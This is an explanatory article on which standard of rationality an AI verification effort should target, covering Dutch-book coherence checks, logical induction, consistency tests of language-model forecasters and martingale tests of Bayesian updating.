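# Which standard of rationality should an AI verification effort target?

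## What does it mean to verify that an AI system is rational?

Economists, statisticians and computer scientists call an agent rational, roughly, when its beliefs are consistent with each other and its choices serve its goals. Researchers have turned this idea into several exact conditions, which do not always agree. A standard of rationality is one of these conditions, stated precisely enough to test a system against. Verifying that an AI system is rational means showing that it meets a particular standard, so a verification effort has to choose one first.

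*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes this choice in general terms. Researchers define a property P and try to design systems that provably have it, hoping the systems will show P when run. P should be something people care about. The choice of P therefore shapes the whole field.

Two of their candidates for P show why the choice of P matters. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action, given its information, at every instant. No such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation time. A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it began to deliberate. A chess program can have that property and still take 10^50 times too long to move, so proving that it is calculatively rational would be of little use to someone who needs a move in time.

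A standard can also exclude systems that engineers use every day. Many reinforcement-learning agents, which learn from rewards, usually take the action they currently rate best but occasionally try a random one in case it is better. Such agents are irrational under axioms that Sunehag and Hutter published in 2015, according to *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026). The survey *(Ir)rationality in AI* (2023) found no unified definition of a rational agent in the field of AI.

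Verification cannot settle which standard of rationality to use. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Their example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which it can do by dumping its container and cleaning up the same dirt again. No proof about the robot would expose the mistake, because there is no separate formal definition of "desirable" behaviour to prove anything against. When the goal is to verify rationality, the chosen standard is ψ, so the case for it has to come from outside the proof.

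### Credence, utility and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, stated as a number from 0 to 1. For a language model, it is in practice the number the model outputs when someone asks how likely a claim is. The elicitation is the procedure for getting that number (the prompt, the format, the session), and rewording the question can change the number. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will occur.

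Suppose an AI system can take a bet that wins €20 if it rains tomorrow and loses €10 if it does not. If the system's credence in rain is 0.5 and each euro counts as one unit of utility, the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so a system that maximises expected utility accepts. At a credence of one third, the two options have equal expected utility, and below that the system declines.

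Utility need not be proportional to money. If the €10 is the system's entire budget, losing it might have a utility of −30. At the same credence, the bet then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 30 = −5, and the system should decline. An observer who sees only the refusal cannot tell whether the system assigns a low probability to rain or a large disutility to the loss, and neither would be irrational. Almost any single choice fits some credence and some utility, so standards for choice apply to patterns of choices.

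The system need not carry out these sums. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, points out that the economic theory requires only that the agent choose what is best by its own preferences, however it arrives at the choice. Even a fixed rule that always gives the same answer yields a rational choice whenever that answer is the best one.

### Four candidate standards

Probabilistic coherence with Bayesian updating is a standard for beliefs. A set of credences is coherent if at least one probability distribution fits all of them. For example, a credence of 0.7 in rain is coherent with a credence of 0.3 in no rain, but not with 0.4, because the two must sum to 1. Bayesian updating, or conditionalisation, requires that after learning some evidence, the new credence in a claim equals the old credence in that claim given the evidence.

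A set of choices meets the standard of expected-utility consistency if an agent maximising the expected value of some fixed utility function could have made them all. The standard does not specify which function.

Ecological rationality judges a decision method by how well it performs in a given environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the analogy of birds feeding where many insects are on plants and few are in flight. A bird that picks insects off leaves does well there, while one that catches them in the air does badly. Likewise, a simple rule that ignores most of the available information can succeed in one setting and fail in another.

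Bounded optimality and resource rationality take the machine's limits into account. Russell and Subramanian formally define a program as bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine could run would do better in a given class of environments. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to human thinking, where the standard is the best trade-off between the quality of decisions and the computational resources used to reach them.

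These four conditions do not cover everything people mean by "rational". In an older, logical sense, it is irrational to assert both a claim and its denial. Coherence already rules this out, since no probability distribution assigns a credence of 1 to both. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) objects more broadly that reducing rationality to consistent preferences redefines the word beyond recognition and loses its link with having reasons. This is a fair point about ordinary usage, but a verifier who wanted to act on it would first need a test of whether a system's reasons are good, which is harder to state than any of the four conditions.

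### What the verifier has to supply

Some standards can be tested using only the system's own answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds tests of coherence and consistent choice that use no outside labels. The verifier writes the questions and so already knows how they are related, for example that "rain" and "no rain" exclude each other, or that one shopping basket costs less than another. The result does not depend on whether it rains.

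Other standards require facts that the system cannot provide about itself.

| Standard | What comes from the system | What the verifier must add |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence and Bayesian updating | Credences, before and after evidence | The logical relations among the claims |
| Expected-utility consistency | Choices from known sets of options | The options and their prices or odds |
| Ecological rationality | Decisions on a sample of cases | True outcomes, and a description of the environment |
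| Bounded optimality and resource rationality | The program, or its decisions and the computation behind them | A utility function, a class of environments, and a model of the machine or a price for computation |

Counting the cost of computation can reverse a verdict on whether a system is rational. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the person already knows, so complying fully with probability theory means calculating it, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. A system that instead gives each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1 departs from the strict theory. If the standard counts the cost of computation, skipping the calculation may be the best thing to do, but someone has to set that cost.

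Some standards also require someone to choose a utility function. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) measures irrationality as the utility a model loses by using its actual reasoning strategy instead of a rational one, so the result depends on whose utility function is used. Doyle had already warned that an artificial agent's preferences may differ from those of its user, its designer and bystanders, and that people often call an agent irrational when it has only acted on preferences they do not share. A standard that needs only the system's own answers avoids this problem, but it does not assess whether the system's aims are good.

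### Three things "checking" can mean

A developer that announces its model has passed a coherence check could be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength.

Verifying that an AI system is rational could mean running an exact check on answers already collected. For example, a developer could ask the system for its credences in twenty related claims, then compute whether any probability distribution fits them. The result has no sampling error, but it applies only to those twenty answers. Andrews stresses that when such a test rests on an "if and only if" theorem, passing it also means that no other test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent.

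Verification could instead mean a statistical inference about answers that nobody has collected. If the developer draws 300 sets of questions at random from a large pool and finds no incoherence in the answers to any set, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate across the pool is below about 1%. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a parallel from driving, where a million miles without a safety driver stepping in suggests a failure rate of less than one per million miles. The inference holds only while conditions stay the same. In the driving example, it may stop holding once human drivers get used to the cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

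The strongest claim would be a proof about the program itself. For example, a small program could give probabilities for rain in three cities. It stores eight non-negative numbers that add up to 1, one for each combination of wet and dry cities, and it calculates the probability of any claim by adding the numbers for the combinations in which the claim is true. Anyone who reads the code can prove, without asking the program anything, that every answer it could give is coherent. The proof assumes that the machine runs the code as written. It also depends on a structure simple enough to reason about, and a large neural network has no such table.

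Dalrymple and colleagues rank methods of this kind on a scale from 0 to 10. They apply the scale to safety, but it suits any property that a verifier can state exactly. Level 1 is ad hoc testing, and levels 4 and 5 use automated tools that search for inputs on which the system fails. They think strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier knows how much of the space of possible inputs has not been covered. At level 9 the verifier has a sound upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read and check.

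Russell and colleagues cite seL4 as an example of a proof about real software. It is an operating-system kernel that its developers checked mathematically against a formal specification. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that proving even fairly simple properties of software takes a great deal of highly specialised labour. They hope AI systems will take over much of it.

### Three questions for any standard

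Before adopting a standard, a verifier needs to know whether a finite set of answers can show that an agent violates it. Some well-known conditions can't be tested this way. The continuity axiom of expected-utility theory, for example, applies to any three options ranked from best to worst, such as winning €20, winning €10 and winning nothing. It requires that, for some probability of winning €20 and otherwise nothing, the agent finds the gamble exactly as good as €10 for certain. A verifier who tries 99 probabilities and never finds indifference has not refuted the axiom, because the right probability may lie between two of them. Andrews therefore relies on theorems about finite sets of choices, which economists developed for data on real consumers.

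The verifier must also be able to compute the answer with a reasonable amount of time and computing power, and the amount needed varies enormously between standards. The coherence check is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and the time to solve it grows only polynomially with the number of claims and of distinct possible states. Checking bounded optimality means comparing a program with every other program that the machine could run. Even if programs could be only 100 bits long, there would be about 10^30 of them, too many to try one by one. A verifier therefore needs a mathematical shortcut, and Russell and Subramanian found one for a simple class of machines.

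A model can pass a coherence check even if its beliefs are badly wrong. For example, a model that gives rain in the Sahara a credence of 0.99 every day, and no rain 0.01, is coherent. Andrews makes the same point about choices: a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility with a terrible set of beliefs and a terrible utility function. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. A bookmaker that lets a model set its odds has good reason to care about coherence in itself, since customers can combine bets to guarantee a profit from incoherent odds. A farmer deciding whether to irrigate needs to know whether it rains on about seven in ten of the days when the model gives rain a credence of 0.7, which a coherence check does not measure.

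## Can a system's probabilities be checked for consistency?

A verifier who knows how a finite set of claims are logically related can check exactly whether a system's credences in them are coherent, meaning that they all fit a single probability distribution. The check uses a theorem that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. Under this theorem, a set of credences is coherent if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against it. A Dutch book is a set of bets, priced at the system's own credences, that loses the system money whatever happens.

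### De Finetti's theorem

Any finite list of claims divides the ways the world could turn out into a finite number of outcomes. For example, "rain in Paris" and "rain in Lyon" give four outcomes, because each city can be wet or dry. Suppose a system states a credence for each claim on the list. For each claim, a bettor can buy tickets from the system or sell tickets to it, including fractions of a ticket. A ticket pays €1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and its price in euros equals the system's credence.

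The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent:

- The system's credences are coherent, that is, some probability distribution over the outcomes fits them all.
- No combination of tickets makes a profit for the bettor in every outcome.

Coherent credences rule out a Dutch book because some probability distribution fits them. Under that distribution, the expected payout of each ticket equals its price, so the expected profit on any combination of tickets is zero. A combination that made a profit in every outcome would have an expected profit above zero, so no such combination exists.

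The proof that incoherent credences always allow a Dutch book uses geometry. If a system gives rain a credence of 0.7 and no rain 0.4, its credences can be plotted as the point (0.7, 0.4) on a graph. The possible outcomes are also points, (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it does not. Every coherent pair of credences is a weighted average of these two points, with the probabilities as weights, so the coherent pairs form the line segment between them. The point (0.7, 0.4) lies off that segment. With more claims, the coherent credences fill a solid shape whose corners are the outcomes.

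If a point lies outside such a shape, a flat plane can separate the two. The bettor sets the stakes using the direction from the point straight across the plane, buying tickets on the claims where that direction is positive and selling them where it is negative. Every outcome lies further in that direction than the system's credences do, so the bettor profits in every outcome. In the rain example, the bettor sells one ticket on each claim, collects €1.10 and pays out €1 whatever the weather.

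### The largest guaranteed profit

A yes-or-no test would fail almost every real system, since a tiny slip in one answer is enough. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, therefore measure how incoherent a set of credences is. Their measure is the arbitrage profit, the largest gain that a Dutch book guarantees per unit staked. Write pᵢ for the system's credence in claim i, and bᵢ for the number of tickets on it that the bettor buys (negative if the bettor sells). Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 if it is false. The arbitrage profit is then

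max over b of [ min over outcomes j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bettor's profit in outcome j. The inner minimum is the profit in the bettor's worst outcome, and the outer maximum is the largest worst-case profit the bettor can get by choosing the stakes. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could double any guaranteed profit by doubling every bet. The calculation is a linear program that maximises a number t, subject to the profit in each outcome being at least t.

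The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the system's credences to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single credence. The proof has three steps:

1. The bettor's worst outcome is as bad as the worst probability distribution over outcomes, because an average cannot fall below the smallest value in it.
2. The expected profit is linear in the stakes and in the probabilities, so a standard result, the minimax theorem, allows the distribution to be fixed before the stakes without changing the answer.
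3. Once the distribution is fixed, the bettor does best by staking everything on the claim where the system's credence differs most from the distribution. The profit is that difference.

An arbitrage profit of 0.05 therefore means that someone could make the credences coherent by changing each by at most 0.05, and that no smaller limit would be enough. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) traces this equality, which predates its use on language models, to 2002 work by Schervish and colleagues.

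Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a language model that forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These ranges do not overlap, so the probability of a return between −1 and 1 should have been 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167.

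A bettor can exploit the gap of 0.0334 by buying a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and selling a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, one of the narrow tickets pays a third, which covers what the bettor owes on the wide one. If it lands anywhere else, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps about 0.011. Raising both narrow credences by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by the same amount would close the gap, apart from rounding.

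Nobody can trade at these prices, and Andrews and Sarkar treat the profit only as a measure. Incoherence also makes forecasts less accurate than they could be, even if the system never bets. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Dragonevskiy extends a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues on replacing incoherent credences with the nearest coherent ones, this time measured by straight-line distance. The replacement lowers the total squared error in every possible outcome. In the stock example, the total over the three credences falls by about 0.0004 whatever the return is. This guaranteed improvement is very small, and most of a forecaster's error usually has other causes.

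### What the check costs

The linear program has one condition for each outcome, so its polynomial running time helps only when there are not too many outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar kept the number small by dividing a day's return into four ranges, which gives four outcomes for one day and 256 for four days.

The number of outcomes grows much faster when claims are logically independent, so that any combination of them could be true. Ten independent claims have 2^10 = 1,024 outcomes, and 30 have 2^30, or more than a billion. A verifier checking a system's credences in 100 independent claims, and in various combinations of them, cannot write the program down in full.

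A cleverer method might avoid listing the outcomes, but probably not in every case. Computer scientists call the general problem probabilistic satisfiability. Given a list of claims, built from simpler ones with "and", "or" and "not", and a probability for each, the task is to decide whether any distribution fits. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in all cases. *The Complexity of Satisfiability in Non-Iterated and Iterated Probabilistic Logics* (2017) describes similar results for formal systems that can express more about probabilities.

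*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) explains why the problem is this hard. If a list of k credences is coherent, it fits some probability distribution in which at most k + 1 outcomes have nonzero probability. A developer could therefore prove that 30 credences are coherent by publishing at most 31 outcomes with their probabilities, and anyone could check the sums. But if every credence is 1, the task is to decide whether all the claims can be true together. This is satisfiability, which is NP-complete, so a fast method for deciding whether credences are coherent would also solve satisfiability quickly.

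Proving that credences are incoherent can be harder than proving that they are coherent. Confirming a Dutch book means showing that it makes a profit in every outcome. This is easy for three claims, which have at most eight outcomes, but may require another enormous search for 100 claims.

These are worst-case results. Practical solvers often use column generation, which starts with a few outcomes and adds others only when they could improve the fit. A verifier may be able to check a particular large set of claims, but can't count on that in advance.

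### Checking small groups of claims

A verifier can reduce the computation by checking only small groups of claims. Dragonevskiy describes this as limiting the bettor to tickets on at most k claims at a time. For any fixed k, the work grows only polynomially with the number of claims. Thirty claims contain 4,060 groups of three, each with at most eight outcomes, which a laptop can check almost instantly. The largest profit found never falls as k increases, and setting k to the total number of claims gives the full check.

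If any group of credences fails the check, the whole set is incoherent, and the proof is short. Checking groups was often enough to show incoherence in Dragonevskiy's tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Bets on a claim and its negation, or on the same claim asked in two formats, guaranteed profits of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

A pass is much weaker evidence, because credences can be coherent in every small group and incoherent overall. Suppose a system gives rain a credence of 0.6 in each of Paris, Lyon and Nice. For each pair of these cities, it also gives a credence of 1 to rain in at least one of the two. (The numbers come from an abstract example in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*.) If every pair includes a wet city, at most one city stays dry, so the expected number of wet cities is at least 2. But the first three credences imply an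 expected number of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The six credences are therefore incoherent, with an arbitrage profit of about 0.033.

Any five of the six credences, however, fit some probability distribution. Without the credence for Nice, for example, the system could give Nice a probability of 0.8, and the chances of a dry Paris, a dry Lyon and a dry Nice would then add up to 1. A verifier who checked every group of up to five claims would therefore find no inconsistency.

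### Logical induction

Coherence also requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what a system already knows, as Savage's bet on a remote digit of π illustrates. No machine can fully meet this requirement. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard for systems that need time to work out what follows from what.

"Logical Induction" sets a standard for a system that assigns prices to logical sentences every day, forever, and can revise them as it computes more. A separate process publishes proved theorems over time. Traders are programs that read the price history each day and place orders at that day's prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to choose its orders on day n grows only polynomially with n.

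Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings under every way of marking sentences true or false that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the prices if the value of its holdings never falls below some fixed floor but can rise without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader that buys one share a day risks a limited amount until the proof appears, and gains 50 cents a day after that. A system is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits its prices.

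Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such systems exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm merges a growing collection of traders into one large trader, limiting each member's budget and giving it a small weight. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. Such prices exist because the rules require each trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. The daily limits add up to less than one dollar, so the large trader cannot exploit the prices. No single trader can either, because if one could, the large trader could too.

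Many useful properties follow from this condition. A logical inductor's prices converge over time to coherent values. If a program can list a series of theorems quickly, their prices approach 1 on schedule, even when the proofs take far longer to appear. For digits of π that are too hard to compute, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits better. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) gives the intuition that if prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a fast program could find, a trader could profit from it.

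A verifier cannot tell from any finite set of answers whether a system meets this standard. A logical inductor remains one even if someone replaces its prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, because the change affects any trader's total gains by only a limited amount. A system could also copy a logical inductor for a million days and then price every sentence at 50 cents forever. It would fail the standard despite its perfect record over those million days.

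Setting deadlines does not help either. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can state, for every theorem, the day after which its price will stay close to 1. A computer with such a rule could decide whether any sentence is provable by looking for a day after the deadline when the sentence's price was not close to 1. That is impossible for theories rich enough to describe computer programs.

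A designer can still prove that an algorithm is a logical inductor, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for theirs. But they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", and a user could not learn from such a proof how incoherent the algorithm's current answers are.

### What the full check found in language models

Andrews and Sarkar applied the full check to 15 language models, from small open ones to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They drew 100 stock-days, each pairing one stock with one date, from August to December 2025. For each stock-day, they showed the model the previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range or combination of ranges. Four ranges can be combined in 14 ways, leaving out the impossible combination and the certain one. The model answered each of the 14 questions in a separate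 session. With all the variations described below, they collected 365,100 answers.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.002. Andrews and Sarkar had noticed in earlier trials that it was unusually coherent and used it for most of their further experiments. Even so, its arbitrage profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding cannot explain these profits, because the answers had four decimal places, and rounding them can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

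The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average arbitrage profit of 0.199, about 100 times as high. On average, making its answers coherent would mean changing at least one probability by about 20 percentage points.

The models differed far less in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, where answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25. Andrews and Sarkar compared all 105 pairs of models and found a statistically clear difference in arbitrage profit for 101 pairs, but in Brier score for only 32. Ranking the models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score still gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean an identical order). This suggests that a coherence check can help rank forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes. However, the evidence comes from one kind of question, and some of the models may have seen the relevant stock prices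 in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

Incoherence rose when the questions linked several events. Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once and asked about each separately, then added 16 questions about both together, such as whether both returns would be in the lowest range. The added questions raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024. Part of that rise could come from the number of questions alone, because a bettor can ignore bets on the new questions, so adding them can never lower the profit.

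They therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four about both stocks. In the linked sets, the four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single-stock probabilities. In the other sets, they did not have to. The arbitrage profit was 0.00097 higher on average for the linked sets. In a similar comparison across two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021, about as large as the model's average in the basic experiment.

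The result also depended heavily on the elicitation method. The table shows how the result for GPT-OSS-120B changed when Andrews and Sarkar varied one of the method's features at a time, using the same 14 events.

| Change to the elicitation | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Prescribe a forecasting procedure | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
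| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Close to zero |
| Average the answers from up to five attempts | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant personal note | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

The irrelevant notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the questioner's phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism about the stock and one in which the questioner guessed a probability of around 70% while admitting they knew little about forecasting. A forecaster might reasonably treat some of these notes as information about the stock and give different probabilities, but the 14 answers given after the same note should still be coherent.

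Random variation explains little of the incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers were the same in all five attempts. When all 14 questions appeared together, the model could make its answers consistent, and almost always did. This makes it hard to certify a model as coherent, because the same model can pass or fail on the same events depending on how the tester asks. People who use a model for forecasts usually ask one question at a time, often with personal details, so a test of all 14 questions together would be weak evidence about the answers they get. Andrews recommends keeping the model in one fixed role within each batch of questions, since it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should be consistent.

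The check doesn't require outcomes, so it also works for events that are years away. For one-day returns two, five and ten years after the forecast date, average arbitrage profits were between 0.007 and 0.008. Andrews and Sarkar caution that their results cover only stock returns, and that the ranking of the 15 models might change if the probabilities were elicited differently.

### Checks on forecasts of real events

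Forecasting questions about politics or technology seldom come with a complete set of known outcomes, so researchers have relied on small groups of claims. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built ten checks, each involving at least two questions but no more than a handful. One requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Another requires that, for two claims P and Q, the probability of P multiplied by the probability of Q given P equals the probability that both are true.

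One test of consistency used 242 questions from prediction markets and 1,000 more generated from news articles. A language model combined these into groups of related questions, and in a separate query, a model rejected groups that lacked the intended logical structure. The forecasting models then answered every question separately.

Unlike Andrews and Sarkar, Paleka and colleagues measure incoherence by the profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market whose prices become more sensitive near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 in a claim and its negation add up to 1.1, and credences of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs are 0.1 away from the required total of 1. The arbitrage profit per unit staked is 0.05 for both pairs, but on Paleka and colleagues' measure the first scores about 0.010 and the second about 0.057. This makes sense if a mistake about a rare event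 matters more, since a probability of 0.01 is very different from 0.11 for someone buying insurance.

They count a group as failing if it scores 0.01 or more, which is roughly the score for credences of 0.5 and 0.6. Some tolerance is necessary because a forecasting model may answer 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and nobody would discard it for that. But the share of groups that fail depends on the exact threshold, which is a choice.

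OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models available at the time, often exceeded this threshold. It failed the negation check on 58% of the groups based on prediction markets and 52% of those based on news. Across the ten checks and both sets of questions, its failure rate ranged from 18% to 66%. These figures describe a 2024 model and are not directly comparable with the stock-market results, which use different questions and a different measure.

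Some checks predicted forecasting accuracy much better than others. Scores on the check for "Q given P" had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the negation check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that did worse on negation were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

One possible reason is that some checks are easy to pass without any knowledge. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question passes the negation check. It would also pass six of the other nine. It would fail the check for "Q given P", because its answer for both claims together is 0.5, where consistency requires 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

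With all ten checks combined, the correlation with Brier scores was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The correlations between models' error rates on a general knowledge test and the same Brier scores were not much lower, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link between coherence and accuracy may therefore exist because more capable models do better at both. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this, and they tested only a few models.

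They also tested directly whether making a forecaster more coherent makes it more accurate. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a model several related questions, calculates the coherent probabilities a trader would use to bet against the model's answers, and returns the corrected probability for the original question. It made GPT-4o mini's forecasts more coherent on the checks it used for its corrections, but did not reliably improve accuracy or results on the other checks.

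If a verifier publishes a fixed list of checks, developers may fix their systems' failures on those checks and little else. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing checks at random, or having an adversary look for the ones a system is most likely to fail. They have also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by the end of 2028, which developers can run now, years before anyone can score the forecasts for accuracy.

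## Can it be checked that a system updates its beliefs as a Bayesian would?

Coherence constrains a system's credences at one moment, not how they change. A system could have credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.6 in no rain in the morning, then 0.9 and 0.1 in the evening, and pass a coherence check both times. A verifier can test the change without knowing whether it rains, by comparing the system's updates with the system's earlier credences. This test covers only the updates the verifier tries, and it doesn't show whether the system started from sensible credences.

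### Conditionalisation

Written as a formula, conditionalisation requires that after a system learns evidence E,

new credence in H = old credence in "H and E" ÷ old credence in E.

Suppose that in the morning, a system has a credence of 0.40 in rain tomorrow, 0.50 in the barometer falling by evening, and 0.32 in both. If the barometer falls, its credence in rain should rise to 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 0.64. If not, it should drop to (0.40 − 0.32) ÷ 0.50 = 0.16.

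The verifier has to collect the system's credences in the hypothesis, in the evidence, and in the two together before the evidence arrives. A jump from 0.40 to 0.90 in the hypothesis isn't enough to tell whether the system updated correctly, because some earlier credences would justify it. For example, a system with a credence of 0.40 in a falling barometer and 0.36 in the hypothesis and a falling barometer together should move to 0.90 when the barometer falls.

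### A Dutch book over time

The philosopher David Lewis argued that a bookmaker can exploit a system that departs from conditionalisation in a predictable way. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument as three trades. Suppose a system's current credence in rain is 0.40, but it overreacts to the barometer, so its credence will go to 0.80 if the barometer falls and to 0.16 if it does not. Each barometer outcome has a probability of 0.5, so the average of the system's future credences is 0.48, which is higher than its current credence. A rain ticket pays €1 if it rains.

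1. In the morning, the bookmaker buys a rain ticket from the system for €0.40.
2. The bookmaker also sells the system a contract that will pay the evening price of a rain ticket. The system's fair price for this contract is €0.48.
3. In the evening, the bookmaker sells the ticket back to the system at the new price, either €0.80 or €0.16, and pays the same amount on the contract.

The evening payments cancel, and the system has its own ticket back. The system has paid €0.48 and received €0.40, so it loses €0.08 regardless of the barometer reading and the weather. The bookmaker needs to know how the system will update, but doesn't need to know anything about the weather.

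Reason and colleagues also calculated the largest loss that such trades can guarantee. Let D be the largest difference between the probabilities that the current prediction and the average future prediction give to any event. If the system must always have enough money to cover what it might owe on the contracts it has sold, the bookmaker can be sure of taking at most a fraction D / (1 + D) of the system's initial wealth. In the example D is 0.08, so the limit is about 7.4%. As with a Dutch book at a single moment, the loss shows that the system's prices are inconsistent, not that either prediction is inaccurate.

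### The martingale property

The bookmaker has no such opportunity if the system's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after new data. This is called the martingale property, and a system that conditionalises always has it. In the example, 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.40. Each update can be large, but the system cannot expect its prediction to rise or fall on average.

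A verifier can test the property with no ground truth:

1. Record the system's current prediction.
2. Draw imaginary data at random from the system's own predictions.
3. Update the system on those data and record its new prediction. With a language model, this usually means adding the data to the prompt.
4. Return to the original state and repeat many times.
5. Compare the average of the new predictions with the original one.

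Real data would work less well, because they could change the predictions simply by showing that the system had been wrong about the world.

The amount of work depends on how many different data the system might see. For one barometer reading, the verifier can try both possibilities and weight them by the system's credences. With many readings, sampling takes less work. In the overreacting system, 100 samples would give an average with a standard error of 0.032, small enough to give some evidence of a gap of 0.08. Equally strong evidence of a gap of 0.01 would take 6,400 samples.

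Reason and colleagues offer a test that the verifier can stop at any time. A simulated gambler starts with €1 and bets on the direction in which the predictions seem to drift. If there is no drift, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20, so reaching it is good evidence of a violation. Failing to reach it doesn't show that the property holds, because the drift may be too small to detect.

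The martingale property can also hold for a system that learns badly. A system has no drift if its credence in rain stays at 0.40 whatever the barometer does, or if it updates backwards, to 0.16 when the barometer falls and 0.64 when it does not.

Testing the credence in "rain and a falling barometer" catches both. If the barometer falls, this credence should equal the credence in rain, and if not, it should be zero. Its average future value is therefore half the credence in rain after a fall. For that average to equal the original 0.32, the credence in rain after a fall must be 0.64, which is what conditionalisation requires. A verifier who tests only the drift in the main prediction is checking a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian updating.

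### When a violation changes a decision

A raw gap of 0.08 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the system's predictions usually move. Reason and colleagues define an incoherence ratio, which despite its name measures departures from the martingale property. The ratio is the squared distance between the current prediction and the average future one, divided by the variance of the future predictions around their average. For the overreacting system it is 0.08² / 0.32² ≈ 0.06. A ratio of 1 would mean the predictable drift and the response to the data contribute equally to the squared movement. The ratio can rank systems on the same problem, but its values can't be compared across problems.

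A violation matters in practice when a system must choose an action now and will evaluate the result using its own later predictions. Choosing which data to collect is a common case. Suppose the system can either read a barometer or buy a satellite image, and must choose whichever will leave it less uncertain about rain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit at a credence of 0.5 and zero at certainty. The barometer is equally likely to move its credence to 0.80 or 0.16, and the image is equally likely to move it to 0.70 or 0.10.

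| Starting point for measuring the reduction in uncertainty | Barometer | Satellite image | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current credence | 0.293 bits | 0.296 bits | Image |
| Average future credence | 0.321 bits | 0.296 bits | Barometer |

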